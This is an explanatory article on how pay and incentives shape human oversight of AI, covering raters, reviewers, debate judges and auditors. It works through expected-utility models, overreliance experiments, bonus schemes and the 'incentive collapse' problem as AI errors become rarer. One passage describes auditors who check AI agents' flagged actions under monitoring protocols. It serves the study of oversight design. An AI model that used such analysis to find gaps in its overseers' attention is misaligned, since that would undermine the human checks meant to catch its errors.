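# How human overseers of AI respond to incentives

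## Who oversees AI systems, and what theory expects of them

Human oversight of AI is the work of rating, reviewing, judging or auditing what an AI system produces or does. During training, people judge a model's answers, and the developer uses their verdicts to adjust the model. Once the model is in use, oversight also includes deciding whether to act on its output. An *overseer* is anyone who does this work. An *oversight protocol* is the set of rules that determine what an overseer sees, decides and earns, and what follows from the decision. The *principal* is the organisation that sets the protocol and pays the overseer.

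Every protocol rests on an assumption about how people will behave under it. A designer who adds a bonus for catching errors, for example, assumes the bonus will make people look for them. Economists have a standard way to predict such behavior, and their predictions for a given overseer depend on the task and the pay.

### Four kinds of overseer

A *rater* compares model outputs and picks the better one. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who compared pairs of answers for the platform Outlier for about five hours a day over about three days.

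A *reviewer* approves AI output or corrects it. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* relays a Guardian account of a woman who worked on Google's AI answers and pictured someone who had just learned they had bladder cancer, sitting in a car and googling the text she was editing. The reviewer's typical mistake is *overreliance*, which *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) defines as accepting AI advice when the person's own judgment would have been better. Job titles don't match these roles very well. Google's contractor employs "raters" who also edit, and Google says their ratings only measure its systems and do not directly affect its models.

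The *judge* of a debate faces a model that knows more than she does. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of code that a person cannot evaluate just by reading it. One proposed remedy is to run two copies of the model, have one point out the flaws in the other's argument, and ask the judge which of them is right.

An *auditor* picks cases to inspect. In the setting AISI has in mind, AI agents do research with little supervision, automated filters flag suspicious actions, and a person must confirm before anything costly happens. The auditor might be looking for a security hole in a codebase she has never seen, among work that is nearly all fine.

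Many people already work as raters and reviewers. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, a firm that supplies them to AI companies, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. Debate judges have mostly been participants in experiments, and auditors of the kind just described are mostly still planned for the near future.

### What overseers earn, and for what

Most advertised pay is hourly. Recruiters offer attorneys up to $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and Mint found up to $250 for a dermatologist and $150 for a poet. These rates are at the top of the market. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor puts its own average at $111 an hour and the average for AI trainers in general at $31. Google's raters at the contractor GlobalLogic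 earn $16 to $21, and a listing for TELUS Digital's *AI Data Annotation Specialist* offers $6 to $18. Interviews by ADM+S, an Australian research centre, suggest that the specialised, well-paid tasks are rare and hard to get. Pay for the same kind of work also varies widely by platform. The job board AITraining.jobs calculated in *The AI Training Rate Card* that on 4 December 2026 the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one to US residents.

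Advertised hourly rates can also overstate what workers earn, because some of their work is unpaid. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 survey in which platform workers in the Global South worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that ratio, a nominal $15 an hour comes to a little under $10.

The argument for paying annotators by the hour is that some items take longer than others. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), a study of contradictions between scientific peer reviews, says it paid annotators for their time because the reviews varied in length and difficulty. An average pair of reviews took 30 to 40 minutes. A fixed price per pair would have favoured annotators who skimmed.

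Other overseers are paid by the item. Freelancers who compared the outputs of two language systems for *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) received $5 for 40 samples, which the researchers expected to take half an hour at most. That is 12.5 cents for up to 45 seconds of work per comparison. A freelancer who halved the time would double her hourly earnings. To guard against rushing, the researchers had a second person label every item. Some hourly contracts also come to resemble pay by the item. A contractor for a leading AI lab told Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that the client slashed the time allotted to each task and withheld pay for any that ran over.

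Pay for accuracy is usually a small addition to one of these. Annotators for *MRMR* (2025), a test set for image and text search, got $7 an hour with a quality adjustment of about 10%, so roughly 70 cents an hour depended on how separate validators judged their labels. Another method is to mix in "golden questions", items to which the principal already knows the answer. In an experiment for *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), each worker did nine comparisons, two of them golden, and earned a bonus for getting both golden ones right.

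The effect of an accuracy bonus depends on which correct decisions it rewards. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of human–AI decisions, contrasts a bonus for overall accuracy with a bonus for being right when the AI is wrong. A bonus for overall accuracy leaves room for overreliance, because participants can earn most of the money by copying a good AI. Rewarding them for being right when the AI is wrong discourages blind copying, but in a study of how far people rely on AI, it pays them for the behaviour being studied.

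Many overseers' pay does not depend on how carefully they review. A hospital doctor, for example, typically earns the same salary whether or not she reads an AI-drafted note closely before signing it off. There is less research than one might expect on how this affects her reviewing. *When Thinking Pays Off* observes that research on overreliance has concentrated on the AI or the person and neglected the incentive structures of the organisations around them.

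### A reviewer who can check or accept

In a simple example, a reviewer gets one AI answer at a time and can either accept it unread or check it. Checking takes effort that she values at 20 cents. It always reveals an error if there is one, and she then corrects it. The AI is wrong one time in ten.

The standard model in economics, as summarised by DellaVigna (2009), in *Psychology and Economics*, has people maximise *expected utility*. For each action *x*, list the possible states of the world *s*, multiply the utility of the outcome in each state by that state's probability, and add up:

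EU(*x*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *U*(*x* | *s*)

The person takes the action with the highest total. The basic model also assumes that people care only about their own payoffs, process information correctly and ignore how the choice is worded.

If the reviewer earns a flat hourly wage, she accepts every answer, whatever the AI's error rate, because checking costs her 20 cents and doesn't raise her pay. She still accepts if she gets a $1 bonus for each correct final decision. The AI is right nine times in ten, so accepting earns her 90 cents on average, while checking always earns the bonus but leaves her with 80 cents after the cost. With a $3 bonus, accepting is worth $2.70 and checking is worth $2.80, so she checks.

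Her *best response* is the action with the highest expected utility, given the pay rule and the error rate, which she doesn't control. If *p* is the error rate, *b* is the bonus and *c* is the cost of checking, then checking is a best response when *p* · *b* ≥ *c*. The bonus must therefore be at least *c*/*p*, which is $2 in the example.

If the principal could observe checking, it could pay 20 cents for each check, but it sees only the verdict. Economists call this problem of hidden effort *moral hazard*. The verdict is rather poor evidence of effort, because a reviewer who reads nothing is right 90% of the time, against 100% for one who reads everything. Principals try to monitor effort in other ways. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, and its spokeswoman told Mint that some contractors had been caught using AI to critique the AI. This kind of software can log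 hours and perhaps catch such shortcuts, but it can't detect whether someone looking at an answer is thinking about it.

A pay rule is *incentive-compatible* when honest or careful behaviour is the overseer's best choice in theory. The $3 bonus is incentive-compatible, but the $1 bonus and the flat wage are not. (A rule is *behaviourally* incentive-compatible if real people who are told the rule behave as the theory intends, which is a separate matter.) The $3 bonus meets the definition only because the principal in the example always learns the truth afterwards. Suppose instead that the principal knows the true answer to two items in nine, as in the golden-question experiment, and pays the bonus only on those. If the reviewer can't tell which items they are, and the AI errs on them as often as on the rest, the smallest incentive-compatible bonus rises from $2 to $9.

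An attorney's $400 an hour doesn't affect the comparison, since she gets it either way, but a high rate can give her something to lose. Suppose she loses the contract over one in every hundred missed errors, and the contract is worth *V* dollars more to her than her next best option. Checking an answer is then worth 0.1 × 0.01 × *V* dollars to her, which exceeds 20 cents once *V* passes $200. So good pay can support checking, provided that the principal discovers missed errors and careful people keep their jobs. The second condition matters because a penalty that falls equally on careful and careless people gives no one a reason to check. It may not always hold, since Dagens PS reports the complaint of a worker who lost an account and $3,000 in unpaid earnings over accusations of cheating, which the worker denies.

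Now suppose the principal chooses the bonus, with base pay still fixed, and the reviewer checks whenever the bonus is at least $2. If each missed error costs the principal $50, accepting answers unread costs it $5 per answer on average, so a $2 bonus is worth paying. If a missed error costs only $10, the average loss is $1, and the principal does better to offer no bonus. Both outcomes are *equilibria*, sets of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone. In the second case, the principal's own interest leads the reviewer to accept everything unread, though a third party who suffers from the errors may prefer that the answers be checked.

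### Where the prediction can go wrong

DellaVigna sorts departures from the standard model into preferences, beliefs and decision making. Each of these can upset the prediction about the reviewer.

The overseer may want something other than money. With the $1 bonus, accepting beats checking by 10 cents, so if she takes even 11 cents' worth of pride in a careful job, she checks. This is consistent with expected utility theory, which allows for any wants, but a forecast based on the pay rule alone would be wrong. Impatience can also change her choice. In a common model of self-control, people multiply the value of everything in the future by a factor β of at most 1. Checking under the $3 bonus brings an expected 30 cents at the end of the month for 20 cents of effort now. If β is 0.6, those 30 cents are worth only 18 to her now, so she accepts. The day before, she sincerely planned to check,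 because the effort and the bonus were both in the future and β reduced them equally.

An experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, which DellaVigna describes, is relevant to a reviewer's work. Sixty students had three weeks to proofread three texts. Those who could hand in everything at any time up to the end found 70 errors on average, those who set their own deadlines found 105, and those who got evenly spaced deadlines found 130. The group with evenly spaced deadlines earned $20, against $5 for the group with only a final deadline. The sample was small, but changing the deadlines had a large effect on how many errors the students found.

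She may also misjudge the odds. Suppose the reviewer with the $3 bonus has seen a long run of good answers and estimates the error rate at 5%. Checking then seems worth 15 cents, which is less than it costs. Or she may overrate her skill and think a glance is enough.

An overseer may also understand the rule and the odds and still choose the worse option. In some models, of which *quantal response* is the best known, such errors are random and more frequent when little is at stake. DellaVigna's category is broader and mostly covers systematic errors, such as overlooking features that aren't salient, relying on rules of thumb, or giving in to social pressure.

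These cases look identical in the principal's records, as wrong answers that somebody accepted, but their remedies differ. If the reviewer is mistaken about the error rate, telling her the true rate costs nothing and corrects the belief, whereas a larger bonus would only outweigh it. Paying the bonus daily helps an impatient reviewer, and raising it has no effect on a reviewer who never noticed it.

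Researchers disagree about how much these deviations matter outside the laboratory. DellaVigna notes the argument that people in markets adapt to the incentives they face and sort themselves into work that suits them, which should shrink the deviations. But people make some important decisions rarely and with little feedback. Overseers seem to fall between these cases. A rater judges thousands of items but rarely learns whether a given verdict was right, so experience probably teaches her far more about the effort checking takes than about its benefits.

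### How the Alignment Project frames the matter

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has included part of this topic in a public research agenda. In July 2025, it launched the Alignment Project with governments, companies and charities to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for the first round and £27 million in total funding. A second round was due to open in summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

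The project's cognitive science agenda deals with raters who make systematic errors because of limited attention, biases or gaps in reasoning, and who have less knowledge than the model they rate. It assumes that each output has a true quality that somebody could in principle establish. AISI calls getting good models from these raters' judgments "a mechanism design problem". In economics, mechanism design means choosing rules under which self-interested people will produce a desired outcome. The agenda uses the term more loosely, and none of its examples changes what the rater earns. The examples include weighting verdicts by the rater's stated confidence, pooling several raters' verdicts, letting raters talk first, giving them more time, and giving them AI assistants, which they might ignore or follow uncritically.

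That is defensible where raters fail because they can't tell good work from bad, since a bonus doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the code will run. It is harder to defend where they could tell but have no reason to try. The reviewer on a flat wage accepts everything unread, and pooling her verdicts with those of colleagues on the same contract adds no information. The agenda's passage on auditors similarly treats the rarity of bad cases as a problem of sustained attention. It surely is one, but rarity also lowers the expected gain from looking.

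AISI's economics agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, does little to fill the gap. Its section on mechanism design has a human principal and an AI agent, and its section on bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited powers of reasoning, is about predicting what powerful AI systems will do. The human side comes up only in a brief suggestion to study cases where principal and agent are both limited and the principal much more so. The economics project that AISI featured among its first grants, led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, likewise designs incentives and information rules around AI systems. Neither agenda's list of problems includes an overseer who earns a wage and finds effort burdensome.

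## Whether payment makes reviewers check

A reviewer on a flat wage has no financial reason to check, but a large enough bonus for correct decisions gives her one. This conclusion assumes that she finds every error she looks for. *When Thinking Pays Off* instead models a reviewer who is sometimes wrong herself, and reports an experiment that paid people to rely less on an AI. The bonuses changed how often people accepted the AI's answers but had little effect on their accuracy. Other experiments suggest that money often has little influence on whether people catch an AI's errors.

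### When a rational reviewer accepts

In the model, the reviewer sees the AI's answer and knows the probability that it is right, P_AI. She can accept it, or she can work out an answer herself. Working it out costs her effort worth *c*, and she gets it right with probability P_H. She earns a reward *r* if the final answer is right and pays a penalty *f* if it is wrong. Her two options are worth:

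Accept: P_AI · *r* − (1 − P_AI) · *f*

Solve: P_H · *r* − (1 − P_H) · *f* − *c*

She accepts when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

P_AI ≥ P_H − *c*/(*r* + *f*)

So she tolerates an AI that is less accurate than she is by at most *c*/(*r* + *f*). If she never makes mistakes and there is no penalty, this is the rule from the earlier example.

Suppose a reviewer earns 6 pence for a right answer, with no penalty for a wrong one. She would pay 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving the problem herself, and she is right 80% of the time when she does. Her threshold for accepting the AI's answer is then 80% minus 16.7 points, or 63.3%. If the AI is right 64% of the time, accepting earns her 3.84 pence on average, while solving is worth 4.80 − 1 = 3.80 pence. She accepts, so the principal gets answers that are right 64% of the time instead of the 80% she could have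 supplied.

This is overreliance by the usual definition, but the reviewer hasn't made a mistake. She knows both probabilities and takes the option that pays better. Training her to judge the AI more accurately wouldn't help, since she already judges it perfectly. Higher stakes would help, since a reward of 60 pence raises her threshold to 78.3%. But if pay depends only on accuracy, the stakes needed to keep her checking grow without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. The next section covers this problem, known as incentive collapse.

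Her choice is less obviously bad overall. Solving would raise the chance of a right answer by 16 percentage points, which is worth 0.96 pence at 6 pence per right answer. It would also cost her a penny of effort. If a right answer is worth only 6 pence to the principal, accepting is efficient. The rule describes a problem when the principal values a right answer at more than it pays, which is probably the normal case in oversight.

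The proposed remedy is a bonus, θ, for right answers that the reviewer works out herself. She earns it with probability P_H, so the acceptance rule becomes:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ · P_H − *c*)/(*r* + *f*)

The fraction disappears when θ = *c*/P_H, which is 1.25 pence in the example. The bonus has to exceed the penny of effort because she makes the effort every time but gets the bonus only when she is right. With this bonus, she accepts only if the AI is at least as accurate as she is.

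A bonus that is too large makes her rely on the AI too little. If the principal pays 3 pence for any right answer and 3 pence more for one she worked out herself, her threshold is 80% + (2.4 − 1)/3, or about 127%, so she would reject even an AI that was never wrong. To set the bonus correctly, the principal has to know how much effort each item takes and how accurate the reviewer is on it. Both vary between people and items, and the principal can observe neither directly.

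### Checking as a third option

Besides accepting the AI's answer or solving the task herself, a reviewer can read the answer for mistakes and redo the work only if she finds one. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to the AI and, if so, how much effort to put into verifying the result. In the model, more effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. The worker's choice depends on how burdensome she finds the task and how good she is at spotting the AI's errors.

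Their model predicts abrupt changes in behaviour. In their main numerical example, the worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. She succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Before counting the effort she saves, delegating without verifying therefore lowers her expected payoff by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units. Suppose she is so poor at spotting errors that verifying isn't worth the effort. If doing the task by hand takes effort worth 1.3 units, she does all of it by hand. If it takes 1.5, she delegates all of it, and success drops at once from 75% to 65%. The institution gains 14 units from a success and loses 12 from a failure, so the drop lowers its expected payoff by 2.6 units. It counts her saved effort at only 30% of its value to her, or 0.45 units, so it is worse off overall.

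A better AI can make this worse, even if workers are unbiased. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. The worker now loses only 0.7 units by delegating without verifying, so someone whose manual effort is worth 1 unit switches from doing the task by hand to delegating it. Her success rate falls from 75% to 70% because the AI improved. Workers who are good at spotting errors can do better with the AI than without it, and Huang and colleagues conclude that once an AI is available, the ability to verify matters more than speed at the task.

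The evidence that people behave like this is thin. To show how one might estimate the model, Huang and colleagues fitted it to data from one clinician who had read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI. A case counted as a success only if the reading agreed with experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded on 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI, while the AI alone succeeded on 14. With the AI, the clinician's average time per case fell from 173 seconds to 117. This is what one would expect if the AI saved effort but somewhat reduced accuracy, though a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

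### An experiment with bonuses for independent answers

*When Thinking Pays Off* tested the bonus on 180 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's label and one of four levels of confidence. They could accept the label or go to a second screen that listed the categories and no longer showed the AI's answer. The researchers chose ten images on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which people did better.

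Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more. The 60 people in each group worked under one of three pay rules:

- **No bonus:** 6 pence for each right answer.
- **Fixed bonus:** 3 pence for each right answer, plus 3 pence if the participant had chosen to solve the image.
- **Targeted bonus:** 3 pence for each right answer, plus 6 pence for solving it, but only on the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

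The effort cost came mostly from the clock, since time spent on one image was not available for the others.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI answers accepted | 0.505 | 0.130 | 0.199 |
| Accuracy, all images | 0.643 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 0.499 | 0.482 | 0.573 |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Solved, with the same answer as the AI | 0.173 | 0.454 | 0.318 |

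Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance of the AI's answers. People in the targeted group accepted 10% of them when a bonus was available and 45% when it wasn't, so they seem to have looked at the pay for each image before deciding. Overall accuracy hardly changed: it was one point lower with the fixed bonus and one point higher with the targeted bonus. Most encouragingly, the targeted bonus raised accuracy by 7.5 points on images where people outperform the AI, which is where a reviewer is most useful.

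The targeted bonus also slowed people down, and they reported a heavier mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 16.3 right answers per person with no bonus, 17.0 with the fixed bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. An employer with a long queue and a fixed number of paid hours might reasonably prefer the fixed bonus or no bonus.

The fixed bonus was probably too generous. The researchers assumed that solving an image takes 20 seconds, and set the bonus so that someone who solved as many as possible would earn the same as someone who accepted everything. But people in this group got through almost 27 images in five minutes and solved most of them. They took an average of 14 seconds or less per solved image, so solving paid better than accepting.

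### How strong the accuracy results are

The accuracy results are much weaker than the paper's significance tests suggest. A *t*-value is the difference between two groups divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction conventionally count as evidence of a real difference. The paper reports a *t* of 5.04 for the one-point gain from the targeted bonus and −133 for the fall in acceptance under the fixed bonus. Both are surprisingly far from zero for groups of 60 people.

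The appendix also gives each effect as *d*, the difference measured in standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, *t* should be roughly 5.5 times *d*. The one-point gain has a *d* of 0.09, which implies a *t* of about 0.5. The 7.5-point gain has a *d* of 0.25, which implies a *t* of about 1.4, but the paper reports 9.69. Neither gain can be distinguished from chance. The falls in acceptance are still far larger than chance would explain, with recalculated *t* values of −8.7 for the fixed bonus and −7.3 for the targeted one.

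The inflated values probably come from the weights. Because some people completed more images than others, the researchers weighted each participant by *n*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of images completed and *p* is, for this comparison, the participant's accuracy. Someone who completed 25 images with 64% accuracy has a weight of about 109, so 60 such people have a combined weight of about 6,500. A test that treated this total as the number of participants would give a *t* of about 5 for the one-point gain, about the same *t* as the paper reports.

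The weights also affect the size of the fall in acceptance. For that comparison, *p* is the share of AI answers a participant accepted, so people who accepted almost nothing get very large weights and lower the bonus groups' averages. The paper also reports acceptance for each of the three kinds of image, and the simple average across them is 0.48 with no bonus, 0.21 with the fixed bonus and 0.33 with the targeted one. By this measure, the targeted bonus reduced acceptance by about 15 points, which is still substantial but only half the fall in the headline figures.

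### Collecting the bonus without doing the work

Some participants clicked to solve an image and then submitted the label the AI had just shown them. One explained that when they were fairly sure and the AI agreed, they took the extra payment. The researchers call this "arbitrage" and report a rate of 45% in the fixed-bonus group and 17% in the group with no bonus.

That count includes honest agreement. The AI was right on about half the images, so someone who solved every image correctly without its help would match it about half the time. People in the bonus groups also solved more images, which gave them more chances to match.

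The ten images where the AI outperforms people provide better evidence. The fixed-bonus group chose to solve about 70% of these, yet 84% of their final answers were right. If the AI was right on all ten, they must have got about 77% of their "solved" images right, although the researchers had picked these images because human annotators disagreed about them. The AI's label evidently guided many of these answers, so the fall in acceptance overstates how independently people worked.

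This loophole is hard to close because the principal still can't observe effort. Refusing the bonus whenever the two answers match would also deny it to reviewers who checked and honestly agreed. Hiding the AI's label until the reviewer has committed to her own answer would prevent copying, but would use up the time the AI was supposed to save.

### A larger study in which the bonus did nothing

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 US crowdworkers a task closer to ordinary review. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Every table came with a figure, supposedly from an AI, and the worker had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves so they could control the errors.

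The researchers varied three things at random. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Some workers had to enter the right figure when they rejected one, and others didn't. Half the workers were told that the most accurate 10% would get a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 fee. The researchers then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

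The bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, on the number of figures workers rejected, on the errors they missed or on the correct figures they rejected. The run of good or bad figures at the start made no difference either. Workers who had to enter the right value rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, as the acceptance rule would predict if rejecting an answer takes more effort. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others).

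The 75 pence bonus was worth very little per decision, which may explain why people ignored it but responded to a few seconds of typing. With one worker in ten winning, it came to an average of 7.5 pence per person for about nine minutes' work. If careful checking doubled someone's chance of winning from 10% to 20%, she would earn another 7.5 pence on average, or three quarters of a penny per table. Participants in the image experiment could earn 3 or 6 pence extra for a single picture, and they knew exactly how to earn it. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

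They also suggest that the workers were already doing their best. Some wrote to the researchers to say they cared about the task, and workers often spent longer on each screen than expected. Their failures often seem to have come from a lack of knowledge. They caught 82% of errors in which the digits were wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to detect.

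Recchia and colleagues likewise found no effect of bonuses on the judges in an AI debate experiment, which a later section describes.

### Whether more effort gives better answers

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses for good work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The bonuses raised quality on some tasks but not others. The researchers concluded that bonuses help only when a task is *effort-responsive*, meaning that workers can do it better by trying harder. The bonus also had to be large enough for workers to notice, but the exact standard for earning it mattered less.

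The earlier condition for checking also applies to a reviewer, with the AI's error rate replaced by Δ, the amount by which checking raises her chance of being right: *b* · Δ ≥ *c*. If checking costs 1 penny and Δ is 20 percentage points, a bonus of 5 pence is enough. If Δ is 2 points, the bonus must be at least 50 pence, and if Δ is zero, no bonus is large enough.

The wider research on crowdwork fits this fairly well. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reviews this research and notes that the early experiments that found no effect of pay on quality used relatively easy tasks, and that in some of them the differences in pay may have been too small to matter. Later experiments used tasks where more effort produces better work, and found that pay improved quality. The review also cites a finding that bonuses mainly affect moderately engaged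 workers, while the most and least engaged hardly respond.

The results of the image experiment could be explained by how much each behaviour depends on effort. A bonus can easily change whether participants accept the AI's answer or solve the image themselves, because that is entirely their choice, but they have little control over how well they recognise a distorted picture. We would therefore expect a bonus to change acceptance a lot and accuracy only a little, with any gain in accuracy concentrated on images where people outperform the AI. The results appear to fit this pattern, although the accuracy gain is uncertain.

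This explanation accounts less fully for the emissions study. Noticing that a figure belongs to the wrong year takes a careful look, while applying an unfamiliar definition takes understanding. If Ho and colleagues are right, the bonus should have helped workers catch wrong years but not errors of definition. The published comparison combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't test this. The timing data are also ambiguous. Workers' time on the task was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (correlation below 0.04), but after the researchers adjusted for attitudes and demographics, slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer errors.

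Ho and colleagues also observed that workers on Mechanical Turk believed a client might reject their work if it was bad enough, so even a fixed fee depended partly on performance. The same probably applies to the emissions study, whose participants had typically done about 500 earlier tasks on Prolific. The study in effect compared workers who could lose their fee for bad work with workers who faced the same risk but also had a small chance of a bonus. A null result from that comparison can't show how people would review if nothing depended on it, which is closer to the position of a salaried employee whose approvals nobody audits.

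### What reviewers believe about the AI

The acceptance rule depends on how accurate the reviewer thinks the AI is. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, can arise when a reviewer overestimates P_AI. In the first example, a reviewer who overestimates the AI by 10 points will accept answers from an AI that is right only 54% of the time. The bonus for independent answers would have to rise from 1.25 pence to 2 pence to offset both her effort and her mistaken belief. That would be too large for a colleague who judges the AI correctly, so no single bonus would suit them both.

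Beck and colleagues have some evidence that such differences between people matter. A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, and the association held after they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a similar result from a classification task, in which people who accepted more of an AI's biased advice also tended to trust AI more in health care, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither result shows that changing people's attitudes would change how they review, because sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

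*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) avoided this difficulty by randomly varying the apparent source of an error. 1,339 Greek teachers each saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 for a student with four correct answers and 2 for a student with one. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

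When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label added 0.30 points to this gap, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The label had no detectable effect when the proposed mark was too generous (−0.11 points, interval −0.63 to 0.41).

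Pay and effort can't explain the difference, because they were the same for both labels. Nobody earned anything for accuracy (each completed survey brought a €0.50 donation to charity), and counting the correct answers took equally little work under either label. But the label explains only a small part of the error that teachers left uncorrected. The harsh mark of 5 was 3 points from the fair mark, and even teachers correcting a colleague removed only a little over half of that gap. Part of the problem seems to be a general reluctance to move far from a mark that someone has already given.

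The researchers think the label had an effect because teachers saw a harsh AI as competent. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for 47%, which add up to more than 100% because the two overlap. This explanation is uncertain, since teachers answered the questions about ability and responsibility after they had given their mark, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's. The effect was largest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The researchers urge caution about these differences because some of the confidence intervals overlap, although Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents them as one of the study's most striking findings.

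Other experts give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent when the two weren't. A bonus for departing from the AI would probably make such reviewers perform worse.

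The same person can also check too little and trust the AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants made less effort when the AI was confident, yet still responded too weakly to its predictions. The researchers attributed much of this weak response to participants' overconfidence in their own information. These people need a reason to check more carefully, but a principal who saw only how often they agreed with the AI could easily choose the wrong remedy. Paying them to disagree, for example, would reward their overconfidence as well as their effort.

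## Motivating reviewers when the AI is rarely wrong

The reviewer in the first example, for whom a check costs 20 cents, needs a $2 bonus per correct decision when the AI is wrong one time in ten. She needs $20 when it is wrong one time in a hundred, and $200 when it is wrong one time in a thousand. Each check takes the same effort but is less likely to change the outcome. When pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate falls toward zero. This is called *incentive collapse*. The main proposal for avoiding it is to plant errors and pay reviewers for finding them. But people also miss rare errors for reasons that have little to do with pay, and a larger bonus may not help with those.

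### The human–AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe the problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they argue that a firm might get its best results from an AI and a vigilant person working together, yet be right not to pay for the vigilance. It might instead limit its use of AI, let the AI work unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI because that gives people a reason to stay alert. Cachon says in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

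The economist Susan Athey and colleagues worked on an earlier version of this idea. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes their concern that giving an AI too much authority can reduce people's motivation, so that drivers stop checking their mirrors and hiring managers put less effort into finding good candidates.

### What it costs to pay for accuracy

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise Bastani and Cachon's result. In their model, the AI's answer is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses how much effort *e* to put into an item, from 0 to 1, at a cost to herself of *c*(*e*). If the AI is wrong, she finds and corrects the error with probability *q*(*e*). She never spoils a right answer, so the final answer is right with probability:

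1 − *p* + *p* · *q*(*e*)

In the model, the reviewer knows the AI's error rate and the pay rule, and she cares only about money and effort. Each additional unit of effort is at least as hard for her as the last. Effort has diminishing returns, and full effort catches every error. The principal can't observe her effort and can't pay her less than zero.

Suppose she earns *R* for each right answer and is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average earnings. She adds effort until a little more of it would cost her as much as it earns:

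*R* · *p* · *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

Here *q*′ and *c*′ are the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. In the simplest version, her chance of catching an error equals her effort *e*, which costs her *e*²/2 dollars, so the condition becomes *R* = *e*/*p*. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the principal wants her to catch half of its errors, the principal must pay her 0.5/0.01 = $50 for each correct item. Her effort costs her only 12.5 cents, and nearly all the money pays for answers the AI got right without her.

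| AI error rate | Pay per correct item | Expected pay per item | Errors caught per 1,000 items | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | 50 | $95 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | 5 | $9,950 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | 0.5 | $999,500 |

Each time the AI's error rate falls tenfold, catching an error costs about a hundred times as much, because pay per item rises tenfold and reviewers have a tenth as many errors to catch.

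Yin and colleagues prove that this holds for any pay rule that is linear in accuracy. If the reviewer is risk-neutral, expected pay per item must be at least *C*/*p*, where *C* depends on the effort the principal wants. Verifying only a sample of her answers doesn't lower this minimum, because the bonus has to rise in proportion.

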